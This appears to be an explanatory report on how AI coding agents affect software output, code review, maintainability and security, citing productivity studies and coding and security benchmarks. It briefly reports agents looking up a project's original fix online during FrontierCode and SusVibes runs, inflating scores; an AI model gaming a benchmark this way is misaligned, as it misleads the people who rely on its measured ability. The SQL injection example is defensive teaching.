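### More apps but no more use

Demirer and colleagues had no direct measure of software quality, so they looked at whether people used the new software. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The monthly number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, to about 42,000 in January 2025, but recovered to about 60,000 by mid-2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, though that growth began before coding agents spread. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

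Total use of new products in their first three months did not increase in any of these places. Apple does not publish download counts for its store, so the number of ratings was the measure of use there. The share of new apps on the store with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

This growing share does not rule out another possible benefit, that people switched to new apps that suited them better, although Demirer and colleagues argue that it does. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings would still rise by a third.

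Low use may mean that the extra apps are poor, or that people have limited time for apps and never come across most of the new ones. The data do not separate these explanations, and they leave out software that firms build for their own use.

### Why unlimited code has a limited effect

To describe how human work limits the gains from AI, Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how easily one input can replace another in production. If σ is well above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the total. At zero, they combine only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and engines. For two inputs, the formula is:

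Y = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here C is the output of one stage, such as code, H is the human effort at the next stage, and Y is that next stage's output. The weight a sets how much Y depends on C. The estimate for σ was 0.25, so ρ is −3.

An illustration with equal weights shows what such a low value implies. Suppose that a is 0.5, that C and H both start at 1, and that human effort stays the same:

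| Amount of code (C) | Calculation | Output (Y) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5 + 0.5)^(−1/3) | 1.00 | none |
| 2 | (0.5 ÷ 8 + 0.5)^(−1/3) | 1.21 | 21% |
| 10 | (0.5 ÷ 1,000 + 0.5)^(−1/3) | 1.26 | 26% |
| Unlimited | (0 + 0.5)^(−1/3) | 1.26 | 26% |

In Demirer and colleagues' formula, doubling the code gives most of the possible gain in output, and even unlimited code raises output by only about 26%. They include this ceiling in an appendix to show how the formula behaves, not to estimate what AI can add to software production.

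They derived the 0.25 from autocomplete alone. Autocomplete helps only with writing code, so in their model any gain at a later stage must come from the extra code. They fitted one value of σ and one weight to the observed gains, using the same two values at each of the five steps from lines of code to releases. The best fit was a σ of about 0.25 and a weight of about 0.75 on the previous stage's output. With these values, the formula turns autocomplete's 228% increase in code into 9% more releases, close to the observed 10%. Unlimited code would also raise releases by only about 9%.

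Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, well above that ceiling. Demirer and colleagues attribute such differences to agents' help at later stages, such as summarizing changes and pointing out what a reviewer needs to know. A modest improvement late in the process can therefore increase releases more than a huge one at the beginning.

Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is only suggestive. It fits two values to five data points and assumes the same values apply at every stage. It also holds human effort constant, although a team whose unreviewed code is piling up can move people into review. Most importantly, it describes how the gains shrink but doesn't establish why. They would shrink in much the same way whether much of the extra code was never worth releasing or good code was stuck waiting for people.

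### The review bottleneck in firms

Chen and Stratton looked for the cause inside companies. They used records on about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted the tools with firms that had not yet done so or never did. The comparison is fair if both groups would have changed in similar ways without the tools.

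After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Coding assistants had smaller effects, and only one, a 9% rise in commits, was statistically significant. These figures are lower than those for GitHub developers, probably in part because they average over everyone at a firm, including people who did not use the tools.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting items in Jira, a program teams use to track tasks. They counted an "issue", such as a bug fix or a small feature, as finished once its code was in use. They also counted "epics", which are whole features or projects. Neither count rose significantly after firms adopted agents. The estimates ruled out a gain above 12%, but not a smaller one.

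Counting tasks would miss a gain if AI led firms to take on bigger ones. To check, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no sign that the average predicted time had changed. They also found no clear evidence that firms produced the same output with fewer people. The data ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but only a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers, so a moderate fall in the number of engineers could have gone undetected.

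Much of the extra effort went into review. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026), quoting a report by the technology site Ars Technica, says that the average time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%. The share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. Firms responded by involving more people, and the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14%.

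In November 2026, Chen and Stratton revised the study, adding data through August. According to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), a blogger's account of the revision, the new version covers 655 firms and finds larger effects from agents. Lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and finished issues by 13.7%, though the last result is of borderline statistical significance. It exceeds the earlier version's 12% limit, which should no longer be treated as settled. The estimate may be higher because newer agents helped more, but the set of firms also changed. The gain in finished work was still less than a third of the gain in code.

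### Worse code or too few reviewers

The longer reviews may be due to worse code, which needs more correction per change, or to a shortage of people to review code that is as good as before. A firm could relieve a shortage by adding reviewers, but if the code is worse, they would spend much of their time on repairs that better code would not need.

The strongest evidence for worse code is the near doubling in the share of pull requests that needed changes. The volume of work does not easily explain this increase. If the total workforce stayed the same, 23% more pull requests and 14% more people reviewing would mean about 8% more pull requests per reviewer. The pull requests can't have become much larger on average either, because lines of code rose only slightly more than the number of pull requests. Reviewers who were short of time would also be more likely to skim and approve than to ask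 for more changes.

However, reviewers may have become stricter. According to Woodruff, one engineer told Chen and Stratton about a company that began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Such a rule could slow review and increase requests for changes even for sound code. But the company introduced the rule in response to faulty code, so stricter review can itself be a result of worse code.

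The rise in comments is weaker evidence. By March 2026, AI tools were writing 23.3% of all review comments, according to the report that Slashdot quotes. If the 35% rise includes those comments, people may have written only slightly more comments per pull request than before. For every 100 comments before the firms adopted agents, there would be 135 afterward, and people would have written about 104 of them.

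The waiting times point to a shortage of reviewers. Woodruff reports that in the revised study, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, and the review then took 58.5% longer. A pull request's own faults can't delay a reviewer who hasn't opened it yet, but faults in earlier pull requests can keep the reviewer busy, so worse code can also lengthen the wait.

Hiring is also a slow remedy. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews, and a new employee needs time to learn it.

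The GitHub results suggest that worse code from agents does not fully explain why gains shrink between commits and releases. Autocomplete users accepted or rejected each suggestion themselves, and their gains still fell from 36% for commits to 10% for releases. Human work other than code review also limits output, since even a developer with no reviewer to wait for has to decide what to build, test it and prepare a release.

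The evidence is consistent with a shortage of reviewers, made worse by lower-quality code. How much each factor contributes is unknown, because neither study measured how many errors the code contained before review. Woodruff finds no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents, and concludes that reviewers were catching the additional faults. That is plausible, but the firms' bug reports do not capture every fault that escaped review, and they do not include data on outages.

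### What newer tools could change

The GitHub study covers people who adopted agents in 2025, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Better models can make the bottleneck worse by producing more code. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits leveled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the newest models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Finished software would keep pace only if each change also needed less human checking.

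AI could do more of that checking. Although about 80% of the firms had used AI for code review by March 2026, it was involved in only 10.8% of pull requests. But some of the work may be hard to hand over to AI. Demirer told MIT Sloan, the business school where he teaches, that AI tools can resolve bottlenecks if the process does not depend on technical or institutional knowledge. The large share of reviews by people who already knew the code suggests that review often depends on such knowledge.

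Chen and Stratton also simulated the years to 2031, and Woodruff describes the results. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These projections depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how much firms could gain from faster review. That potential gain also gives firms a reason to review code less carefully. Woodruff points out that approval times fall whether reviewers understand changes more quickly or read them less carefully, so a firm would also need to track faults in its released software to know which had happened.

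## Whether AI-written code is fit to merge and maintain

Automated tests check only the behavior that somebody thought to test, so code can pass them and still not be ready to merge. The tests don't show whether another developer can follow the code or how hard it will be to change later. Reviewers have to judge both themselves, which slows approval.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that works but that a maintainer would send back. A C++ project needed a single function for printing all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function but used it only for the first line of each multi-line warning, and sent the other lines directly to the error output. If somebody later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings would go there. A test that compares the program's output with the expected text cannot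 detect this flaw, because the user sees the same text either way.

Tests can also give wrong results. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software engineers examined suspect tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks used to compare AI models, and judged 34% of the full set faulty. Some tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete change could pass. Others required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they failed changes that worked.

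### What maintainers accept

METR's March 2026 study measured how often code that passes automated tests would also satisfy a maintainer. It used SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, an AI agent receives a description and the code from before the fix, and the tests check whether the agent's change works.

METR paid four maintainers to review 296 of these AI-written changes as if they were ordinary pull requests. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The changes came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

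The study assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes covering 27 problems and found a valid fix for only one problem.

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes that had already been merged, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to compare the models with people. An acceptance rate of 34% therefore becomes 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because every human-written change passed the tests.

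Suppose a model's changes pass the tests on 60% of problems and satisfy the maintainers on 25%, a gap of 35 percentage points. The adjustment raises the 25% to 37% and narrows the gap to 23 points. METR's actual results were similar, with an average gap across the five models of 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

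The adjustment is imprecise because it rests on only 47 human-written changes. Chance could have moved their 68% acceptance rate by about 13 points in either direction, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted could be at 42% to 62% of the human level. METR's published margins of error leave out this uncertainty.

The baseline may be low because the maintainers were fussy or because they noticed errors that the original reviewers had missed. METR asked them how close each change was to being acceptable, and they rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every change above that mark as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so fussiness about finishing touches doesn't explain the gap.

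### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes failed to solve the problem or contained bugs, even though they passed the tests. Others solved the problem but broke something else. The rest worked but were poorly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that failed to do the job. They accepted only slightly more changes from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, on many problems where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 produced working solutions whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was clearly weaker on code quality than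 the Claude models of the time.

METR also converted the results into time horizons, the length of task a model is predicted to complete half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. Both estimates are rough because SWE-bench Verified contains few long tasks.

Maintainer acceptance may also have been improving 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence is weak. The result mostly disappears when METR includes only models that were the best available at release, and it does not hold for scikit-learn.

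### How far METR's result reaches

The models had one attempt and no feedback, so METR does not claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable changes. It expects better instructions to solve many of the quality problems.

Other features of the study could have biased the result in either direction. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which helped the AI. But they may have recognized some of the unlabeled human-written changes, which were already part of their projects, and this could have raised the human baseline. They also worked without the automatic checks their projects normally run. The problems were small, with an average human fix of about 17 lines, so the study is weak evidence about large features.

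Agents' pull requests do better in real projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimated that projects merge 84.3% of pull requests from Claude, 73.5% from OpenAI's Codex and 43% from Cognition's Devin. These rates are hard to compare with METR's because people in real projects choose which tasks to give an agent and can ask for corrections before merging. Some may also have lower standards than METR's maintainers.

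Merging doesn't guarantee quality either. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI agents' pull requests for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Projects merged 73.5% of them. Many of the merged pull requests introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker, often while removing old ones, and a few introduced security warnings that nobody visibly discussed.

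### Tests on models from 2026

FrontierCode, the test that includes the C++ example, applies maintainers' standards to newer models. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria. A change scores zero if it fails any requirement the maintainer considers essential. Otherwise it earns points for meeting further criteria, such as readability.

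Some of FrontierCode's criteria cover work that METR told its maintainers to ignore. For instance, an agent has to write tests for its change, and FrontierCode runs these tests on the original code, where they should fail. If they pass, they don't detect the problem the agent was supposed to fix.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 51.8% on all 150 tasks. Its score depended heavily on which tasks were counted. It scored 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which implies roughly 87% on the easiest 50.

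Scores have since risen. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, a ranking of models, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first in October 2026 with 54.6% on the hardest 100 tasks. The rise from 34.3% is only a rough measure of progress because the scoring changed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version gives zero to runs that looked up a solution online, and Cognition's public ranking now uses version 2.0.

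Cognition, which created FrontierCode, sells a coding agent that competes with some of the agents FrontierCode tests. Automated checks, rather than the maintainers, applied the maintainers' criteria to each submission, with an AI model judging matters such as readability. The scores also lack a human baseline. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of changes written by people, so experienced contributors might also score well below 100% on FrontierCode, and without their score it is unclear how 54.6% compares with human work.

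### What warnings and complexity scores measure

Two studies from 2026 followed whole projects for months after the projects adopted AI tools, whereas a maintainer judges one change at a time. Both studies measured the code with SonarQube, which analyzes code without running it.

SonarQube flags possible bugs, possible security flaws and code that may be hard to maintain. Its complexity score estimates how hard the code is to follow. A loop or an if statement normally adds one point, but an if statement inside a loop adds two because the reader has to keep both in mind. A loop containing an if statement therefore scores 3, compared with 2 when the if statement follows the loop.

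Neither figure is a count of bugs. A warning can be false or trivial. A function that uses the wrong tax rate may produce no warnings and have a complexity of zero, and a correct function may score high because it handles many special cases. Both studies also used whole-project totals, which tend to rise as a project grows even if the new code is as good as the old.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

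*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted the code editor Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and identified them by their Cursor settings files. It compared changes in these projects with changes in later adopters and in 1,380 similar projects without such files. The similar projects were matched by programming language and earlier activity, including whether that activity was growing or shrinking.

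Developers added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month after adoption, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings rose by 30.3% on average and complexity by 41.6%, and these increases lasted. The share of duplicated code did not change significantly.

Much of the rise in warnings seems to come from the projects' growth. In a further analysis by He and colleagues that accounted more closely for changes in size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but code complexity was still about 9% higher in projects that used it.

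Projects with more warnings and higher complexity also grew more slowly afterward. This could help explain why the early gain faded, but the increases were far too small to explain all of it. He et al. suggest that many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and used it less. A settings file shows only that somebody in the project tried the tool. Warnings and complexity rose by more than the average in projects where the people who edited these files did most of the work, which makes it more likely that Cursor was the cause.

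The comparison projects may have used other AI tools, such as Copilot or ChatGPT, so the study measures only what Cursor added to normal practice at the time.

### Projects that adopted agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, January 2026) used nearly the same method to study coding agents. It dated adoption from a project's first pull request by an agent, usually in the spring or summer of 2025. It separated 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI code editor use from 117 that had already used one. The table compares both groups with the Cursor projects.

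| Projects | Lines added per month | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Adopted agents as their first visible AI tool | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Adopted agents after an AI code editor | −6% (not significant) | +19% (not significant) | +43% |

Projects new to AI produced much more output after adopting agents, but their code complexity was 21% higher in the month of adoption and about 49% higher five months later. Projects that already had an AI editor gained almost no output from agents, yet their complexity rose at least as much.

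That last result would be the most worrying, because those projects did not get extra output in return, but the evidence for it is also the weakest. Only 73 comparison projects matched this group. The group's complexity was also unusually high two months before the first pull request by an agent, which an agent can't have caused. Agarwal and colleagues think such early differences were too isolated to show a steady trend, but acknowledge that they are a concern.

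### Whether another developer can extend the code

Complexity matters mainly because it could slow down the next person who works on the code. Borg and colleagues measured this directly in a two-phase experiment. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a small Java application for finding recipes. In the second, another 75 extended that code by hand so that searches could account for cost. Of these 75, 40 were randomly assigned code written with AI help and 35 were assigned code written without it.

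Participants who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, against 173 minutes for the others. The 37-minute difference has a confidence interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so it could easily be due to chance. The finished code was nearly identical in quality, averaging 8.49 and 8.44 on CodeHealth, a scale from 1 to 10 that deducts points for features known to make code harder to understand. The automated tests ran a median of 70% of the lines in both groups.

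The trial found no sign of harm, but it could have missed a moderate amount. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 people in the second phase and got 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The confidence interval extends to an extra 38 minutes, which is 22% of the time the group without AI-assisted code needed. Timing was also a problem because about half of all participants took breaks, and many of the times are their own estimates.

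The random draw made the two groups of second developers comparable, but the developers whose code they received still differed. People who liked working with AI wrote the AI-assisted code, and more of them were beginners in Java. The second developers may therefore have been responding to these differences as well as to the effects of AI. Only code that passed a set of automated tests went on to the second phase, so the trial also leaves out any AI-assisted work that failed.

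### How the findings can all be true

The project studies measured all the code a project accumulated, while Borg and colleagues measured the time needed for one set task. Suppose a project has 100 functions with 5 points of complexity each, and AI helps its developers add 40 more of the same kind. Total complexity rises by 40%, but a developer changing one function finds it as easy to read as before. It becomes harder to find the right function among 140 and to keep all of them working.

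The volunteers' code shows that a very large addition can still score well on quality. In the first phase, the median AI user added 123 lines and the median person without AI added 166, but four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each. One of them added 10,788 lines, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a large styling library. This code had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase. Borg and colleagues warn that AI could bloat projects even if each file is well written.

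Volume cannot be the whole explanation, since Cursor projects had higher complexity even after He and colleagues accounted for size. Borg and colleagues found a possible sign of the same problem. People extending AI-assisted code made an already complicated function worse in 55% of cases, compared with 31% for people extending code written without AI. However, the AI-assisted code group more often removed such a function (20% against 9%), and their overall scores were no lower.

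The tools differed too. Most AI users in the trial worked with autocomplete or a chat assistant in late 2024, and none handed the whole task to an agent, so they could reject clumsy code line by line. A person who receives a finished pull request from an agent has to decide how much of it to send back, and METR's study suggests that in 2025 these pull requests often needed changes.

A maintainer's rejection is also compatible with the trial's result. Maintainers can reject a change for breaking their project's conventions even if another developer could easily extend it. The same code might cause no difficulty in a small recipe application with few conventions.

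Finally, the trial covered a single handover, but poor structure can cause problems over years. Some researchers have tried to study the longer term by measuring how long agents' code lasts before somebody changes or deletes it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) finds that the conclusion depends on how researchers measure survival.

Of the three kinds of evidence, the trial by Borg and colleagues comes closest to measuring maintainability in practice, but it is small and its tools are old. The project studies are much larger and include agents, but a rise in complexity is only indirect evidence that later work will take longer. Finding out whether the extra complexity slows people down would require a similar trial with code from current agents and a larger project.

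### Written instructions for agents

Some projects keep written instructions for AI tools alongside their code. These might forbid unexplained numbers in the code, or require an agent to run the project's style checker before calling a job finished. Without such instructions, an agent has to work out the project's conventions from the code or from what the developer happens to mention.

Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, went back to the projects in the January study to see whether these files made a difference. They could still trace 509 of the 518 projects that had adopted agents. Of these, 273 had instructions or other settings for AI tools, and 236 had none. The main comparison covers only projects where agents were the first visible AI tool:

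| Change after adopting agents | No instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings | +24% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added per month | +48% | +69% |

Complexity rose about half as much in projects with instructions, even though their code output rose more. We would expect this if the instructions worked, but teams that write instructions may also review code more carefully or pay for better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues could not observe either, and they present the link as a hypothesis to test.

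The timing makes the link harder to interpret. Among the projects in the main comparison that had instructions, only 3.8% added their first file before the month they adopted agents, and the rest added it that month or later. If teams wrote instructions because agents were already causing problems, the true benefit could be larger than it appears in the table. But teams may also have written them because the agents were doing well and seemed worth the effort, which would make the files look more effective than they were.

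The gap may also be due to chance. Complexity rose significantly in both groups, but that doesn't show that the two increases differ. If instructions made no difference, a complexity gap this large would still appear nearly one time in five, based on the published standard errors and assuming the groups are independent. The evidence for a gap in warnings is weaker still, and warnings in the group without instructions were already elevated before those projects adopted agents.

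A drop in warnings could also overstate the benefit, because an agent that has to run a checker before finishing will remove whatever the checker detects, whether or not the code becomes easier to maintain. Complexity scores are less likely to mislead in this way, because few teams would tell an agent to reduce them.

Instructions nevertheless take little effort to try. Most are a few pages long, and in a separate sample of company projects, teams never revised 73.8% of the instruction files after adding them. A firm could test their effect by adding instructions to a random selection of its projects and comparing how much work reviewers send back in those projects and in the rest.

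## Security flaws in AI-written code

Code can pass its tests, read well and follow a project's conventions while still letting an attacker do something its author never intended. Suppose a library's website lets readers search the catalog by author. The program builds a query, a request in the database language SQL, by joining whatever the reader types to some fixed text:

```
query = "SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = '" + name + "'"
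```

The single quotation marks show the database where the name starts and stops. A search for Morrison works. A search for O'Brien fails, because the database takes the apostrophe for the end of the name and tries to read the remaining letters as part of the command. An honest reader gets an error message. An attacker could type a command after the apostrophe and make the database reveal readers' home addresses. Security specialists call this flaw SQL injection, and the usual defense is to send the name separately from the command:

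```
db.execute("SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?", [name])
```

The database now treats anything the reader types as a name. Both versions pass a test that searches for Morrison. Someone who asks an AI tool for a catalog search box has no reason to mention the difference.

### How a security benchmark works

Researchers test whether AI tools add such defenses unprompted by giving them tasks where a flaw is possible, without mentioning security. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 of these tasks, three for each of 150 real vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, they had a project's flawed code and a corrected version. They removed the flawed part and asked an agent to write a replacement. The three tasks differed in whether they removed only the affected functions (155 lines on average), the whole files (1,782 lines) or a larger section of the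 project (4,120 lines).

The agent receives a description of what the missing code should do. It can build the project, run it and write its own tests, but it has no internet access and only one attempt. Hidden functional tests then check ordinary use, and hidden security tests attack the running program. In the library example, a functional test would search for Morrison, and a security test would submit a name containing a command and check that the database did not run the command.

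Wu and colleagues checked the tests against both the flawed and the corrected code. Both versions had to pass the functional tests, but only the corrected version could pass the security tests. They also pasted the correction into the flawed code as a comment, which has no effect when a program runs, and made sure that the code still failed the security tests. Many older tests for these vulnerabilities inspected the text of the code, so flawed code could sometimes pass if it contained the right comment.

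The main score counts only tasks where the code passes both the functional tests and the security tests, because a program that does nothing has nothing to exploit and would pass every security test.

### Most working solutions kept the flaw

In the October 2026 results, six leading agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 most often produced code that was both functional and secure, doing so on 25.1% of tasks. The other five agents did so on 16.4% to 24.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked on 89.1% of tasks and was also secure on 24.7%, so about 72% of its working solutions had the vulnerability.

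An agent that secured a task at one size often failed at the others. Even the best agent secured all three sizes for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities. The six agents also succeeded on different tasks, and 44% of the tasks had a secure solution from at least one agent. Having a second model review the first one's code might therefore help, although reaching 44% would require someone to pick the secure code every time the agents disagreed.

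Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3.8-Max, one of the six models. That model also helped write the tests and instructions, but it ranked in the middle of the six, so there is no sign that it benefited. Anthropic's safety system rejected some of Claude Fable 5's attempts, so the model's score may slightly understate how securely it can program.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, found a similar gap with older models. They studied "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want to an agent and accept the result with little checking. Their test, SusVibes, first appeared in December 2025 and has 186 tasks taken from open-source Python projects. Claude 4 Sonnet's code worked on 57.0% of the tasks but both worked and was secure on only 11.8%, so about 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

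In one SusVibes task, the agent had to rewrite a password check for Django, a toolkit for building websites. The secure version does dummy work when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. Claude 4 Sonnet's version answered immediately in those cases. It checked passwords correctly, but an attacker could time the responses to learn which usernames exist.

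Gemini 3 Pro's code worked about twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro's in the same agent software (37.1% of tasks against 18.3%), but only about 35% of the working solutions from each model were secure.

Later SusVibes scores are hard to compare with the original ones. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) noticed in *SecureVibe* that agents often searched online for the project's original fix, so they blocked such searches in their own runs. Scores from runs that allowed these searches could be too high.

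### Why agents leave flaws in

When an agent's code fails a security test, the agent has often tried to make it secure. *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models and agents on 307 tasks that came with a written description but no existing code, then examined a sample of the failures. Of the ten programs in the sample that mishandled dangerous input, nine contained a check that looked reasonable but did not stop the attack.

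In the library example, deleting apostrophes from authors' names would be a partial defense. It would block the attack through the name, but not one through a search by publication year if the program puts the year into the query without quotation marks. It could also make authors such as O'Brien impossible to find.

Agents can test their work, but they write the tests themselves. Patir and colleagues found that agents submitted their code once these tests passed, even when the tests didn't cover attacks that the code failed to block. Wu and colleagues describe a similar failure by Kimi-K3, which had to rebuild a feature for importing files. It wrote 33 checks and fixed a problem with damaged files. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the files with a function that creates whatever kinds of objects the file specifies. Claude Fable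 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of that function and passed.

Agents did best when the defense was part of ordinary careful programming. They wrote working, secure code in 34% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, which involve precautions such as checking that data fits into the space reserved for it. They almost never succeeded when the defense depended on an unstated policy. Across all six agents, only 1 of 144 attempts kept private data from leaking, and only 3 of 126 stopped outsiders from using the server to reach off-limits addresses. An agent can work out from the code how much space the data needs, but which details are private depends on who will use the software and for what.

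Wang and colleagues examined whether agents considered security risks by comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with the small model Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes tasks where both had written working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test for the hidden risk. The gap in planning correlated with the gap in security at 0.50, but the gap in testing correlated at only 0.19. The gap in writing a relevant defense had the strongest correlation, 0.65, which is unsurprising because the security tests check whether a defense works.

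Remembering public code can also lead an agent to repeat its flaws. Wu and colleagues' security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each agent and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original public code, including the vulnerability.

### What reminders and training change

Wu and colleagues repeated their test with four of the agents, adding one sentence asking for code that was "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". GPT-5.6 Sol's combined score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained about 16 and 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. The functional scores changed little. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's code was still broken or insecure on more than half of the tasks, and the added sentence did little to prevent leaks of private data or requests to forbidden addresses.

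Security advice helped less in SusVibes, where the agents had a general reminder from the start. Zhao and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to identify likely risks before writing any code. Its combined score rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share of tasks with working code fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Telling it exactly which type of flaw to avoid raised the combined score only to 15.1%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model focused on security and neglected other requirements. The agents in the October 2026 test were much newer, which may be why a simple reminder helped most of them without this drop in working code.

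Training can also change what an agent does unprompted. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen 3.5 35B on a mixture that included examples of identifying unstated risks and writing security tests, and another on a similar number of examples that were all coding tasks. When building web applications from scratch, the first copy produced functional and secure code on 32.2% of tasks, compared with 24.1% for the second and 18.5% for the original model. When adding features to existing projects, the first copy scored 12.7%, the second 10.0% and the original 13.3%, so neither kind of training clearly helped there.

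Wang and colleagues then added a second stage of training that taught the model to imitate what it would have written if given a hint about the flaw. They tested it on 78 SusVibes tasks with kinds of flaw that were absent from its training. The number of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 6 with the original model to 15. But the number of working solutions, secure or not, also rose from 16 to 30, so much of the gain came from the model writing more code that worked.

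### Veracode's simpler test

Models score much higher in tests by Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding vulnerabilities. In each task, a model completes a single function from a comment describing what it should do, and Veracode's own scanner then looks for flaws (Veracode, *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update*, 2026). The 80 tasks cover four kinds of flaw in four programming languages, with five tasks for each combination.

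In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, AI-written code contained a known vulnerability in 44% of tasks, for an overall pass rate of 56%. Models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection and 87% of those on cryptography. They passed only 15% of tasks on cross-site scripting, where text submitted by one visitor runs as code in another visitor's browser, and 12% of those on log injection, where an attacker forges entries in a program's records. These four rates average 49%, which doesn't match the overall rate even though the test has equal numbers of tasks for each flaw. Veracode may have used a different set of models to calculate the overall rate than it used for the individual flaws.

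In October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported a higher average pass rate of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for first at 73%. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) compared the two rounds and found that nearly all the improvement came from better results on log injection. The pass rates for SQL injection and cryptography barely changed, and the rate for cross-site scripting rose only to 18%.

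Veracode called 73% a record and gave the previous high as 68%. But a year earlier, Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. On an 80-task test, the difference between 72% and 73% is about one task.

Veracode has a commercial interest in showing that AI-written code needs scanning, and its scanner reports suspicious code without carrying out an attack. The figures are still useful for comparing models on a few common flaws, but they provide little evidence of whether an agent can keep a large project secure.

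### Why the rates differ so much

The tests use different tasks and count different things as success:

| Test | Task | Model | Working code | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | Rewrite code that once had a vulnerability | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 28% |
| SusVibes | Rewrite Python code that once had a vulnerability | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
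| DualGauge | Write a Python program from a description | GPT-5.4, in the agent Codex | 46.7% | 24.3% | 52% |
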